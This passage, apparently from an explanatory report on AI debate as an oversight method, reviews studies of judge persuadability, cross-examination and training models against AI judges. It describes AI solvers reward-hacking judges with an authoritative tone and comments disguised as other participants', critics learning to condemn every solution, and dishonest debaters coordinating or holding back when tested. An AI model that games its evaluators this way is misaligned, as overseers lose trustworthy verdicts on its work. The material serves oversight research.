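If the copy had followed the rest of the debate, it could have picked whichever meaning suited its side. If the copies could talk to one another, they could agree on a story, just as suspects could if police didn't question them separately.

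The same problem came up in a puzzle about an iceberg with an air bubble inside it. The dishonest debater said that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower, its displacement increases and water spills out of the tub. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice and the air together. If it means the ice alone, the ice may displace more water without the total going up. If it means both, the claim that the iceberg sinks is false, because the air escapes. A copy has to choose a meaning before it knows which objection is coming.

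In theory, cross-examination lets perfect debaters settle every problem in NEXP, a class that contains PSPACE and is believed to be larger. NEXP covers problems with proofs so long that checking them can take exponential time. A judge couldn't read such a proof, but could question separate copies of a debater about small parts of it and check that their answers are consistent. In practice, Barnes and colleagues wrote only that the method seemed promising in several examples. Because people can't be copied, the researchers proposed substitutes, such as a teammate who leaves the room and later answers from notes written before the disputed exchange, but they had not tested that version.

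Barnes and colleagues also worried that the game might have no equilibrium, meaning no stable pair of strategies, and that training might therefore produce strange or unstable behaviour. A dishonest debater does best when all its copies give the same answer and the opponent can't predict that answer. If the opponent is the same model, whatever helps the copies coordinate also helps the opponent predict their answer.

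Irving used a similar device in a 2025 post for UK AISI on debates with judges who sometimes make mistakes. Alice argues that a statement is true, and Bob argues against it. Bob may overrule a small share of the human judges' answers. If he could choose which ones during the debate, he could overrule whichever answers hurt his case. So the protocol takes a snapshot of Bob, called Cliff, at the start and asks Cliff whether to overrule each answer. It resets Cliff before every query, which keeps his decisions consistent.

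The organisers also test Cliff on a sample of questions to check that he doesn't overrule too many. If Cliff could remember earlier queries, he might hold back during the test and overrule more answers afterwards. Irving acknowledged the practical difficulty that Cliff would have to work out a great deal in advance.

### Do AI systems keep to an assigned position?

A debater's position can change during a discussion even when its name and instructions stay the same. In *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*, Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024) wrote life stories for 40 Republican and 40 Democrat agents and had them debate gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration. Some debates included a third agent, whose only instruction was "You are an American". The agents repeatedly rated how serious the problem was, from 0 to 10, without seeing one another's ratings.

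The partisan agents gradually moved towards the third agent's view, which hardly changed. They drifted the same way when that agent was absent, so its arguments can't be the whole explanation. Even pairs of Republican agents became more moderate when they talked to each other, whereas people who already agree often become more extreme. The researchers then trained a model on 2,000 answers written from one party's point of view. The agents kept their life stories, but their opinions now drifted towards the model's new leaning.

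These models are old, and newer ones may hold their positions better. But the problem persisted in 2025, when *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* found that DeepSeek-R1 was poor at keeping to assigned political views.

Drift matters for oversight because it can be mistaken for persuasion. If a judge with an assigned belief changes its answer, a good argument may have convinced it, or it may simply have drifted from its role. A panel of copies with different assigned views may also revert to the view they share from training, in which case their agreement is little evidence of the quality of the arguments.

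A debater that keeps to its assigned side may still argue better for one side than the other. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) measured four models' opinions on 145 subjective questions, most of them moral dilemmas, and then had the models debate both sides. All four were more persuasive when their side matched their own opinion. However, when another AI judge compared individual arguments, it rated those against the model's opinion as clearer and more relevant. None of the questions had a right answer, so the experiment didn't measure accuracy. But if the pattern holds for factual questions, a debater assigned the right answer would be at a disadvantage whenever it leaned towards the wrong one.

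One way to detect drift is to keep a record of each agent's position outside the language model. Yang, Flechtner and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Engine*, built a system that extracts arguments from a discussion, scores the strength of each one from 0 to 1 and calculates the agent's stance from the total:

*L* = Σ *pᵢ* ln(1 + *sᵢγᵢ*), *S* = 2/(1 + e^(−*L*)) − 1.

Here *pᵢ* is +1 for an argument in favour and −1 for one against, *sᵢ* is its strength, and *γᵢ* is how much weight the agent gives it. The stance *S* runs from −1 (opposed) to 1 (in favour). An agent that starts with one argument in favour, with strength 0.8 and full weight, has a stance of 0.29. If it then hears an argument against, with strength 0.6 and half weight, its stance falls to 0.16. The model receives this number and writes its next message to match, so anyone can trace a change of stance to a particular argument.

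In tests, another model's ratings of what the agents wrote had a correlation of 0.96 with the assigned stances. This makes the system useful for keeping a debater to its role, but less useful for finding out what stance an ordinary AI judge would take, because the formula, rather than the model, sets the stance.

### Should judges know who is speaking?

Labels showing who gave each answer can mislead a panel even when every participant keeps the same identity. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, tested this in discussions where each copy of a model saw one other copy's answer. They compared the usual prompt, which tells each copy which answer was its own, with an anonymous version that removed these labels and shuffled the answers.

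Choi and colleagues found that when two copies of Qwen-32B disagreed on medical exam questions, and labels showed which copy gave each answer, they switched to the other's answer 80% of the time and kept their own 19%. Without labels, the figures were 51% and 49%. The labels made models more likely to follow the other copy in 18 of 20 combinations of model and test. Hiding them reduced the rate at which Qwen-32B gave up right medical answers by 64%, but reduced the rate at which it corrected wrong ones by only 15%. Across the models and tests compared, however, hiding the labels left accuracy largely unchanged.

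In a further test, agents had roles such as "Doctor" and "Assistant". The agents followed the Doctor on 52% of medical disagreements and the Assistant on 64%. Both roles were about equally accurate, so hiding the labels lost no useful information. Hiding them could do harm if one participant knew more than the other.

Anonymity doesn't remove every unfair advantage either. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), AI agents negotiated budgets under aliases, which hide cues about status. In 5,947 of these discussions, agents still had more influence if they spoke later, or if they had instructions to write longer messages or cooperate less.

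Participants can be held accountable while staying anonymous to one another. The judges could see only aliases, as the experts in a Delphi exercise do, while the organiser keeps a private list of which model uses each alias. The organiser can then drop an unreliable debater, or give more weight to judges that have been right on similar questions, without anyone on the panel deferring to a participant because of its name.

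When judges can't check a claim, the speaker's record may be their best evidence. They could see the record without the name, for example "right in 36 of 40 similar cases". A direct test would keep the questions and arguments the same and vary only whether judges saw such records. None of the experiments described here did this. Choi and colleagues varied labels that weren't based on any record, while *CoopEval* measured cooperation, not accuracy. Since the models in *CoopEval* handled records poorly, it is probably safer for the organiser to weight votes by record than to have AI judges interpret the records themselves.

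## How persuadable should a judge be?

A judge who never changes an answer gains nothing from a debate, because the verdict is always what the judge believed beforehand, regardless of the speakers' records or reasons. A judge who always adopts the last speaker's answer is no better. If that speaker is right half the time, the judge will also be right half the time, however much the judge knew at the start.

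For judges between these extremes, let *a* be the chance of starting with the right answer. Let *c* be the chance that the exchange corrects a judge who starts wrong, and *h* the chance that it misleads a judge who starts right. Accuracy afterwards is

*a*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *a*)*c*.

Argument therefore helps only if it corrects more judges than it misleads, which means that

*c*/*h* > *a*/(1 − *a*).

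For a judge who starts at 41% accuracy, *c*/*h* has to exceed about 0.7, so argument can help even if it misleads judges who are right somewhat more readily than it corrects judges who are wrong. For a judge who starts at 85%, the ratio has to exceed 5.7.

Both starting points come from the 2026 panel experiment by Carro and colleagues. People who read a debate alone started at 41% accuracy. They corrected about 35% of their wrong answers (*c*) and abandoned about 11% of their right ones (*h*), a ratio of 3.3. If a judge who started at 85% changed answers at the same rates, accuracy would fall to 81%. This may partly explain why Claude Sonnet 4, which started at 85.3%, did worse after a debate.

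### Moving easily and moving the right way

The formula can also separate how easily a judge moves from how well:

change in accuracy = (*c* + *h*) × (*c*/(*c* + *h*) − *a*).

The sum *c* + *h* measures how persuadable the judge is. The arguments move the judge's accuracy towards *c*/(*c* + *h*). If *c* is 40% and *h* is 10%, this is 80%, so a judge who starts at 60% accuracy rises to 70%, and one who starts at 90% falls to 85%.

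How persuadable a judge should be depends on how accurate it is before the debate and how accurate it would be if it followed the arguments. It should be easy to persuade only when following the arguments would make it more accurate. A developer can estimate both accuracies on questions with known answers, but the estimates may not hold for harder questions or better debaters.

A rise in accuracy also doesn't prove that a judge can tell good arguments from bad. If *c* and *h* are both 40%, the arguments favour neither side and move every judge's accuracy towards 50%, so a judge who starts at 30% improves to 46%. Experiments on judges with false beliefs should therefore report *c* and *h* separately.

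### Judges who already hold a view

Rahman and colleagues recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective. They judged specific claims, such as whether infected people without symptoms may carry as much virus as people with them. Two GPT-4o debaters, or a single GPT-4o consultant, argued for three rounds and could cite sources that the judge had no access to. The judge could ask questions after each round. There were 448 sessions of each kind, and the published counts give these rates:

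| Judges | Protocol | Right at the start (*a*) | Corrected when wrong (*c*) | Misled when right (*h*) | Right afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | Debate | 64.2% | 43.4% | 13.4% | 71.1% |
| Mainstream | Consultancy | 63.4% | 42.2% | 36.1% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | Debate | 62.0% | 46.3% | 17.2% | 69.0% |
| Sceptical | Consultancy | 59.3% | 48.9% | 25.2% | 64.3% |

Across both groups, debate corrected people about as often as consultancy (45% against 46%) but misled them half as often (15% against 31%). Almost all of debate's advantage came from fewer people abandoning answers that were already right.

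The consultancies suggest why it matters that a debate has an opponent to answer a false case. Judges who were wrong switched in 75% of sessions when a consultant correctly contradicted them, but judges who were right still switched in 51% when a consultant wrongly contradicted them. Judges did respond to the quality of the case, but they also trusted a lone challenger a great deal.

In debates, confident judges appear to have been harder to correct than unconfident ones, but no harder to mislead. People who began with a confidence below 40 gave up wrong answers 61.5% of the time, compared with 33.3% for those who began above 70. The two groups gave up right answers at nearly the same rate (11.8% and 13.1%).

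The researchers didn't assign people to protocols at random, which weakens the comparison. Everyone did the consultancies first, and the researchers then chose 51 of the 68 for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The two sets of sessions began at similar accuracy, but this is only partly reassuring, because skill and practice at weighing arguments would probably lower *h* rather than raise *a*.

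The experiment is also a weaker test of prejudice than its recruitment suggests. Sceptics started only about two to four points below people with mainstream views, so their general beliefs can't have biased them much on these particular claims.

The published version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* adds climate change claims to the study of human judges and reports that debate outperforms consultancy by 4 to 10% across the two topics. The second topic makes it less likely that the result depends on something peculiar to the pandemic.

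### AI judges with borrowed beliefs

Rahman and colleagues also gave GPT-4o the demographic details and COVID-19 beliefs of their human participants and had it judge the same claims. With these personas, it was right in 78.5% of debates when the debaters knew the persona, and in 77.3% when they didn't. Without a persona it was right in 69.8%, about the same as the human judges.

In consultancies, the personas raised the model's agreement with the verdicts of the people it imitated from 52.2% to 64.7%. In debates, it agreed with the corresponding person about as often with a persona (66.1%) as without one (67.9%), so something other than closer imitation must have raised its accuracy there. It may also have known many of the answers already, and a final score doesn't separate what a judge knew from what it learned in the debate.

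AI judges also ruled on climate claims. On both topics, a consultant who argued for the wrong answer sharply lowered GPT-4o's accuracy, while debate gave steadier results. The climate scores need some care because 146 of the 184 claims were true, so a judge that called every claim true would have scored 79%.

### When the debaters become more persuasive

Better advocates could raise both *c* and *h*, and the formula doesn't predict which will rise more. Encouragingly, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* reported that debate between more persuasive models made judges more accurate.

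Like Michael and colleagues, Khan and colleagues let the debaters, but not the judge, read a science fiction story. Each question had one right answer and one plausible wrong one. A program marked every quotation that matched the story, and judges were told to trust only marked quotations. To make a debater more persuasive, the researchers generated up to 16 versions of each argument and had another model pick the one most likely to win over a judge. That model hadn't read the story either, so nothing in the selection directly favoured the truth.

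They measured persuasiveness with Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. A debater rated *E*₁ beats one rated *E*₂ with probability

1/(1 + 10^((*E*₂ − *E*₁)/400)).

Each model got one rating for arguing the right answer and another for arguing the wrong one. When two copies of a model debate, the gap between these ratings determines how often the judge is right. If the rating for the right answer is 100 points higher, the judge is right 64% of the time, and if it is 200 points higher, 76%. Suppose a model starts with a gap of 100 points, and a method of persuasion adds 300 points to its rating for the right answer and 200 to its rating for the wrong one. The model now argues for the wrong answer much more persuasively, but the judge's accuracy still rises from 64% to 76%.

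In a tournament among 20 versions of four models, the gap did widen as overall ratings rose. With consultants, the same methods lowered accuracy because they helped the wrong answer more than the right one. Suppose consultants arguing for the right answer convince the judge 80% of the time and those arguing for the wrong answer 50%. The judge is then right 65% of the time. If selection raises these figures to 85% and 70%, accuracy falls to 57.5%. A consultant that always won would lower accuracy to 50%, the same as for the judge who believes whoever spoke last.

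| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

This is among the best results for debate, but the setting suits debate unusually well. The story contains the answer, and debaters cannot forge marked quotations. A debater defending the wrong answer has to explain away real passages while its opponent looks for more. Choosing the best of 16 arguments is also weak optimization pressure compared with training a model on thousands of verdicts.

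The truth seems to have less of an advantage when there is no text to quote from. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that AI systems were generally more persuasive than people, but that arguing for the truth helped them less than it helped people. Among listeners with low confidence, the AI systems were as persuasive for false answers as for true ones. In the formula, *c* and *h* were roughly equal for these listeners, so the arguments pulled them towards 50%.

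False arguments did relatively worse against listeners who were already confident of the truth. An overseer can't rely on this, because only 21% of initial answers had a confidence of at least 90%, and 45% of those were wrong. The researchers suggest that truth's advantage may shrink as AI systems become more persuasive, whereas Khan and colleagues found the reverse in debate. Both can be right, because an AI assistant in conversation has no opponent and so is closer to a consultant than a debater.

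Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) report in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI is now more persuasive than even skilled human persuaders. This is a reason not to have a person argue the honest side of a debate against an AI system, since the person could have the better case and still lose.

### Should debaters be open to persuasion too?

A debater with an assigned answer has to keep defending it even after its opponent has refuted it. Zero-sum rewards put similar pressure on a debater that chose its own answer. Suppose the reward is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss or a concession, and the debater would win with probability *p* if it carried on. Its expected reward for carrying on is 2*p* − 1, which is higher than −1 if it has any chance of winning, so it never gains by conceding.

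A developer could set a small penalty for conceding, say a score of −0.5. The debater would then do best to concede whenever *p* is below 25%. But because *p* is the chance of convincing the judge rather than of being right, a debater with a true answer that is hard to explain would also concede, and the judge would mistake this for an expert admitting an error.

Letting each debater choose its side avoids some of this, because a model needn't argue for an answer it thinks is wrong. But it may choose the answer it thinks the judge prefers. Carro and colleagues tested this in their 2025 experiment on moral dilemmas. Before each exchange, they told the model about a judge whose values conflicted with its own. For example, a model that put duty above retribution would learn that the judge was vindictive and inclined towards vigilante justice. The models often took the judge's side, but they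 rarely abandoned their own view when they were given no description of the judge.

Having an opponent didn't reliably reduce side-switching. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched sides more often in consultancy, but the two OpenAI models switched more often in debate. Switching wasn't obviously good strategy, since the models argued more persuasively for views they held and the judge that actually ruled had no persona. A debater's choice of side is better evidence if the debater knows nothing about the judge's opinions.

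The judge in these debates, Claude 3.5 Haiku, was hard to persuade. In the version where both debaters wrote simultaneously, it ruled on each question 24 times, with different pairs of models and with the sides and the order swapped. On average, 84.5% of the rulings on a question favoured the same answer. Carro and colleagues infer from this that the judge's prior beliefs mattered a great deal, but some answers may also be easier to defend. With no right answers to compare against, the judge's consistency could reflect either stubbornness or good judgement.

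When debaters spoke in turn, the judge favoured the second speaker in nearly every pairing. The second speaker had the last word in each round.

There is some evidence that a model's willingness to revise its answer is useful to a judge. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* reports simulations in which one model gives an answer, which it may later change, and a second model challenges the weakest part of the case for it, then accepts or rejects the answer. The table compares answers that the second model accepted and the first model never changed with the answers from all other runs.

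| Answering model | Questioning model | Test | Accepted unchanged | All other runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 | GPQA Diamond | 93.5% right | 51.1% right |
| GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4-mini | GPQA Diamond | 97.6% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | GPQA Diamond | 97.3% | 90.7% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 | Humanity's Last Exam | 15.2% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 59.0% | 31.0% |

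Answers accepted unchanged after questioning were usually good, except when Haiku questioned Sonnet on the harder test. In that case, Haiku accepted 32% of the wrong first answers unchanged and only 25% of the right ones. It probably failed to identify which parts of those answers to challenge.

Haiku did much better on the easier test, even when Sonnet was told to defend an answer it knew to be wrong. Haiku accepted the wrong answer in 12 of 198 runs. That rose to 18 when Sonnet was also told that its questioner was a smaller model and that it should keep up a convincing defence, but the difference is small enough to be chance.

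### Accepting a claim only if it passes checks

The main proposal in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* is meant to keep persuasion from affecting the verdict. A person questions one AI system about a fixed claim and accepts the claim only after it has passed enough checks. Each check must have a known limit on how often it passes a false claim, whatever the AI system says. The person may also ask for explanations, but these don't count towards acceptance.

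Multiplying large grids of numbers, or matrices, offers a good example, and load calculations for bridges often require it. Suppose an AI system claims that grid *A* times grid *B* gives grid *C*. Redoing the whole multiplication is slow. Rusins Freivalds published a quicker test in 1977:

1. Toss a coin for each column of *B*, and add up the columns that come up heads.
2. Multiply *A* by the resulting single column.
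3. Add up the same columns of *C*.
4. Compare the two results. If they differ, the claim is false.

For instance, let *A* have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and *B* the rows (2, 0) and (1, 3). The correct product has the rows (4, 6) and (10, 12), but the AI system writes 13 instead of 12. If the coins select only the left column, both methods give 4 and 10, and the error goes unnoticed. If they select only the right column, one method gives 6 and 12 and the other gives 6 and 13. The coins select the right column half the time, so the check catches the error half the time. The check catches any other wrong product at least as often. Whatever the other coins show, including a faulty column rather than leaving it out changes the difference between the two methods' results, so at most one of those two choices can make the results match.

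After three such checks, a false claim survives with a probability of at most ½ × ½ × ½, or 12.5%.

People also make mistakes when they carry out a check. If *q* is the limit for a perfectly executed check, and the person executes it correctly with probability at least *r*, the limit becomes

1 − *r*(1 − *q*).

With *q* at 50% and *r* at 90%, a false claim can survive one check up to 55% of the time and three checks up to 16.6% of the time. Errors also hurt true claims, because one failed check leads to rejection. If the AI system gives an adequate answer in 99% of rounds, a true claim passes each round at least 0.99 × 0.9 = 89.1% of the time.

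| Checks | False claim accepted, no human error | False claim accepted, 90% execution | True claim accepted, 90% execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | at most 50% | at most 55% | at least 89.1% |
| 3 | at most 12.5% | at most 16.6% | at least 70.7% |
| 5 | at most 3.1% | at most 5.03% | at least 56.2% |

The protocol keeps a running score that starts at 1. Each passed check divides the score by that check's limit, and a person who will tolerate false acceptances 5% of the time waits for the score to reach 20 (1/0.05). With no human error, five passes bring the score to 32. With 90% execution, five passes bring it only to 19.9, so the person needs a sixth. A person who runs out of time before reaching the threshold must reject the claim, even though it may be true.

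### What the checks must not share

The limits can be multiplied only if each check's limit holds whatever happened in the earlier rounds. In the matrix example, the person must therefore fix all three grids before starting, toss new coins for every check, and keep the AI system from learning the tosses in advance. If the person reused the first tosses, a false claim that passed once would pass every time, so three checks would give no more protection than one. Asking an AI system three times whether it is sure has the same fault, and there is no known limit even for asking once.

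A 2025 version of the protocol assumed full statistical independence between rounds, but the newer proof doesn't. The AI system may adapt its answers to everything that has happened so far, provided that the next check still has its stated chance of exposing a false claim.

The same requirement applies to the person's reliability, but it is harder to meet because an AI system could give accurate answers in a form that makes the person more likely to make mistakes. A 90% success rate averaged over many people and tasks therefore doesn't establish that *r* is 90% against an AI system that is trying to confuse them. Nobody has yet measured these rates with people. The models' acceptance rates in the simulations don't test the guarantee either, because the models weren't carrying out prescribed checks with known limits.

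Random checks are also weak when only one of many places contains an error. Suppose a conference timetable has to meet 100 requirements, such as not putting a speaker in two rooms at once, and it breaks one of them. A randomly chosen requirement has a 1% chance of being the broken one. If the person carries out each check correctly 90% of the time, they would need 332 passed checks to get the risk of false acceptance below 5%. Checking all 100 requirements once would be less work.

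The protocol lets the person follow up whatever looks suspicious, as long as some rounds remain random, but only the random rounds count toward the guarantee. If they make up a fifth of all rounds on average, the timetable requires 1,663 passes.

Most of the bridge dispute doesn't fit this pattern. The panel can verify the postman's addition and could test a matrix product with coin tosses, but no known limit applies to how a concrete deck spreads weight. Even if the multiplication is correct, the engineers may have put the wrong numbers into the grid. A panel could verify whatever has a usable check and hear argument only about the rest, but its verdict on the rest would still depend on *c* and *h*, which may change as debaters learn what convinces their judges.

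## Does the verdict stay reliable when AI systems are trained to win it?

How often arguments correct or mislead a judge depends on which arguments it hears. Training changes those arguments by reinforcing whatever won, and a wrong answer that the judge accepts gets the same reward as a right one.

Suppose 20% of a model's solutions to hard problems are right, 70% are clearly wrong, and 10% are wrong but convincing to the judge. The judge accepts 80% of the right solutions, 5% of the clearly wrong ones, and 95% of the convincing wrong ones. Each round of training multiplies each kind's share by its acceptance rate, then rescales the shares to add up to 100%.

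| Rounds of training | Solutions that are right | Solutions the judge accepts | Verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 29% | 83% |
| 2 | 58% | 86% | 49% |
| 10 | 26% | 91% | 25% |
| 20 | 6% | 94% | 10% |

The judge does not change during training. Training helps at first because it removes clearly wrong solutions. Later, convincing but wrong solutions become the majority because the judge accepts them slightly more often than correct ones. A developer without an answer key sees only the acceptance rate, which keeps rising.

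An AI system can therefore hack a judge without intending to deceive it. The judge only has to accept some kind of wrong work more readily than right work. If this judge accepted the convincing errors 75% of the time, training would eventually favor right solutions. But the judge's accuracy on a test before training would be 85% in that case and 83% in the original example, so average accuracy on ordinary work is a poor guide to what training will do.

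### Training with and without a critic

In early training experiments, researchers assigned the answers that debaters defended. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), by Arnesen, Rein and Michael, reported that training debaters this way made judges more accurate, which earlier attempts had failed to show. But each debater had to argue for a wrong answer half the time, so the experiment couldn't test whether training improves a model's own answers.

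Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a judge's verdict stays reliable when a model is trained to win it, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems using reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a model supplies the rewards. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which was not updated during training and could solve about 67% of the problems itself. The model in training began slightly below that level and soon passed it.

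In the baseline, the model wrote a solution and the judge decided whether the final answer was right. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic that read the solution and argued against it before the judge ruled. The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes accepted it, the solver's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25. A third version based rewards on the answer key, to show roughly how well the model could do with perfect verdicts.

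In the baseline, which had no critic, the solver's rewards kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. The solver learned to write in an authoritative tone and to add remarks disguised as other participants' comments. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the solver's accuracy stayed near its peak. Peak accuracy was 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with one and 77.3% with the answer key, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and the answer key.

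To measure the judge's reliability, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient:

(*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*)/√((*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*)).

Here *TP* and *FN* count the right solutions the judge accepts and rejects, and *FP* and *TN* count the wrong ones it accepts and rejects. A perfect judge scores 1 and guessing scores about 0. Suppose 75 of 100 solutions are right. A judge that accepts 70 of the right solutions and 10 of the 25 wrong ones scores 0.58. If hacking leads it to accept 74 right solutions and 22 wrong ones, its score drops to 0.24, while its accuracy falls only from 85% to 77%.

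The lasting accuracy matters more than the two extra points at the peak. Without an answer key, a developer can't tell when to stop training, so a method whose accuracy declines after its peak is dangerous to use. The two-point gain is also less certain than it looks. Kenton and colleagues ran the baseline three times and debate four times, and they acknowledge that their comparison was overconfident because it treated several attempts at the same problem as independent.

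Debate used a learning rate four times lower and spent only half of each batch on the solver, but slow training is unlikely to be the only reason the judge stayed reliable. The researchers matched each player against slightly earlier and later versions of its opponent, and both players seemed to have mostly stopped improving after about 40% of training. The judge remained reliable well beyond that point. Still, an equal learning rate would have been a cleaner test.

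### When the critic hacks the judge

The result also depended on limiting the length of critiques. In preliminary runs without a limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic won almost every time, because the judge favoured long arguments. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain a subtle mistake. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless the developer restricts the players.

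Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment, which Kenton and colleagues discuss. They trained Qwen3-30B on easier competition problems, with a weaker model as judge, and limited its private reasoning to 768 tokens. The solver's accuracy rose, but the critic learned to condemn solutions regardless of quality, and the judge increasingly rejected correct ones.

The answers could improve while the verdicts got worse because training compares attempts with one another. A solver still gains by being right if the judge accepts right solutions more often than wrong ones. If a harsh critic cuts acceptance to 10% for right solutions and 2% for wrong ones, right solutions are still rewarded five times as often. But the same verdicts would be nearly useless to someone deciding whether to rely on a particular answer, because that person would reject 90% of the right solutions. A protocol can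 therefore provide useful training rewards without being a reliable check on finished work.

Rewards also influenced critics more than instructions did. Kenton and colleagues told some critics to act as honest brokers who confirm correct solutions, and told others to make the strongest case against the solution. Both groups ended up equally adversarial. Critics often conceded early in training but rarely did later. If a protocol asks debaters to cooperate but rewards them for winning, the request may stop having any effect.

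Training against the judge can also help the overseer. When the researchers told the solver to give wrong answers, this training overcame the instruction, and accuracy recovered to about its usual peak. They call this a mild test, since a model that learned dishonest aims in earlier training might be harder to correct than one merely following a prompt.

### A stronger judge or a smaller gap?

Kenton and colleagues write that hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the model it judges. If the size of the gap matters more, any fixed judge will become unsafe as models improve. If the judge's own ability matters more, a developer could gain a lot by finding a better judge.

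Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tried to separate the two explanations by training small models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics problems, with one fixed judge at a time and no critic. The table shows eight of his twelve combinations. The judge's skill is the chance that it scores a random right answer above a random wrong one, so 50% is no better than guessing. The acceptance figures use a threshold at which the judge initially accepted 80% of right answers.

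| Model in training | Judge | Judge's skill | Wrong answers accepted at the start | Wrong answers accepted late in training | Model's accuracy, start to step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 74.0% | 44.9% | 99% | 33% to 9% |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | 84.4% | 26.5% | 86% | 33% to 25% |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | 88.5% | 16.1% | 47% | 33% to 33% |
| 0.5B | OLMo-2-7B | 82.9% | 26.8% | 89% | 33% to 21% |
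| 0.5B | Llama-3.1-8B | 84.2% | 28.2% | 76% | 33% to 30% |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 67.7% | 55.5% | 98% | 61% to 43% |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | 80.8% | 35.9% | 78% | 61% to 59% |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | 87.3% | 21.8% | 54% | 61% to 61% |

Every judge in the table came to accept far more wrong answers. The most skilled judges were the most reliable, but even they accepted about half of the wrong answers by the end. The seven-billion-parameter judge accepted an answer that got every earlier step right but then added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41.

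No combination of model and judge produced a clear, lasting gain in accuracy. Wang repeated the training with rewards from the answer key to check whether the method was too weak. The larger model then gained 5.4 points, so the judge at least partly explains its earlier lack of progress. The smaller model gained only 2.2 points, which could be due to chance, so its flat results are weaker evidence that the judges were the problem.

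The clearest evidence on the size gap between judge and model comes from a comparison Wang planned in advance. The three-billion-parameter judge was about six times the size of the small model, and the seven-billion-parameter judge was about five times the size of the larger model. If relative size determined how long a judge lasted, the smaller judge should have lasted at least as long as the larger one. Instead, the small model learned to fool it 3.5 times sooner. Across all twelve combinations, more skilled judges ended up less deeply fooled (correlation −0.69), but Wang says twelve are too few to formally separate the effect of skill from that of relative size.

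Nearly all of these judges were at least as large as the model in training, whereas the main worry in scalable oversight is a judge weaker than the model it oversees. Kenton and colleagues weakened a judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words, and hacking began sooner. But this both lowered the judge's ability and widened the gap between judge and model, so the result fits both explanations. Developers can learn more about a judge's reliability by measuring how readily it accepts wrong answers than by looking at its size or general reputation.

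### What a critic has to add

Kenton and colleagues could not say exactly why the critic kept their judge reliable. Experiments without training offer some clues. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a strong model solve problems in programming, logic and mathematics. A second copy of that model, the critic, decided for itself whether it agreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. The comparison version had no critic, and the solver defended its own answer.

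The table gives the results for programming and logic. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of right solutions that the judge accepts and the share of wrong ones that it rejects. The last two columns show the share of correct verdicts for which the judge checked the claims itself instead of summarising what it had read.

| Solver and critic | Judge | Task | Change in balanced accuracy with a critic | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
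|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.3 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Logic | +13.1 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.1 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.7 | 67% | 53% |

In mathematics, the larger Qwen pair gained 6.3 points and the gpt-oss pair 5.8, while the smaller Qwen pair had no significant gain. Where the critic helped on code and logic, it mostly stopped judges from accepting wrong solutions. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports that these errors fell by 7.3 to 10.0 points, while judges rejected correct solutions about as often as before. Reducing wrong acceptances is more valuable for training, because rewarding wrong work does more harm than rejecting correct work.

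According to Elasky and colleagues, a critic helps only if it is better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks its claims. In one programming task, the solver had to build a branching network of *n* points whose branch sizes added up to a given total. The lowest possible total is 2*n* − 1, but the solver's program rejected only totals below *n*. The judge first accepted the program after running through the supplied examples. When the critic pointed out that three points can't give a total of 3, because the minimum is 5, the judge worked through that case and rejected the program.

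In another task, the critic correctly objected that a program failed when the input was zero. The judge made a table of checks that included a special rule for zero, though the program had no such rule, and then dismissed the objection with high confidence. Elasky and colleagues conclude that the judge had the useful objection in the transcript but treated it as testimony to reconcile with the rest.

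The critic's approval influenced even the judges that did check. The judge in the larger Qwen pair accepted 87.5% of right solutions when the critic approved them and 46.6% when it did not. Part of this gap arises because critics make mistakes on harder problems. But it also suggests how a critic with an incentive to win could do harm, as the critic in Wells and colleagues' experiment did.

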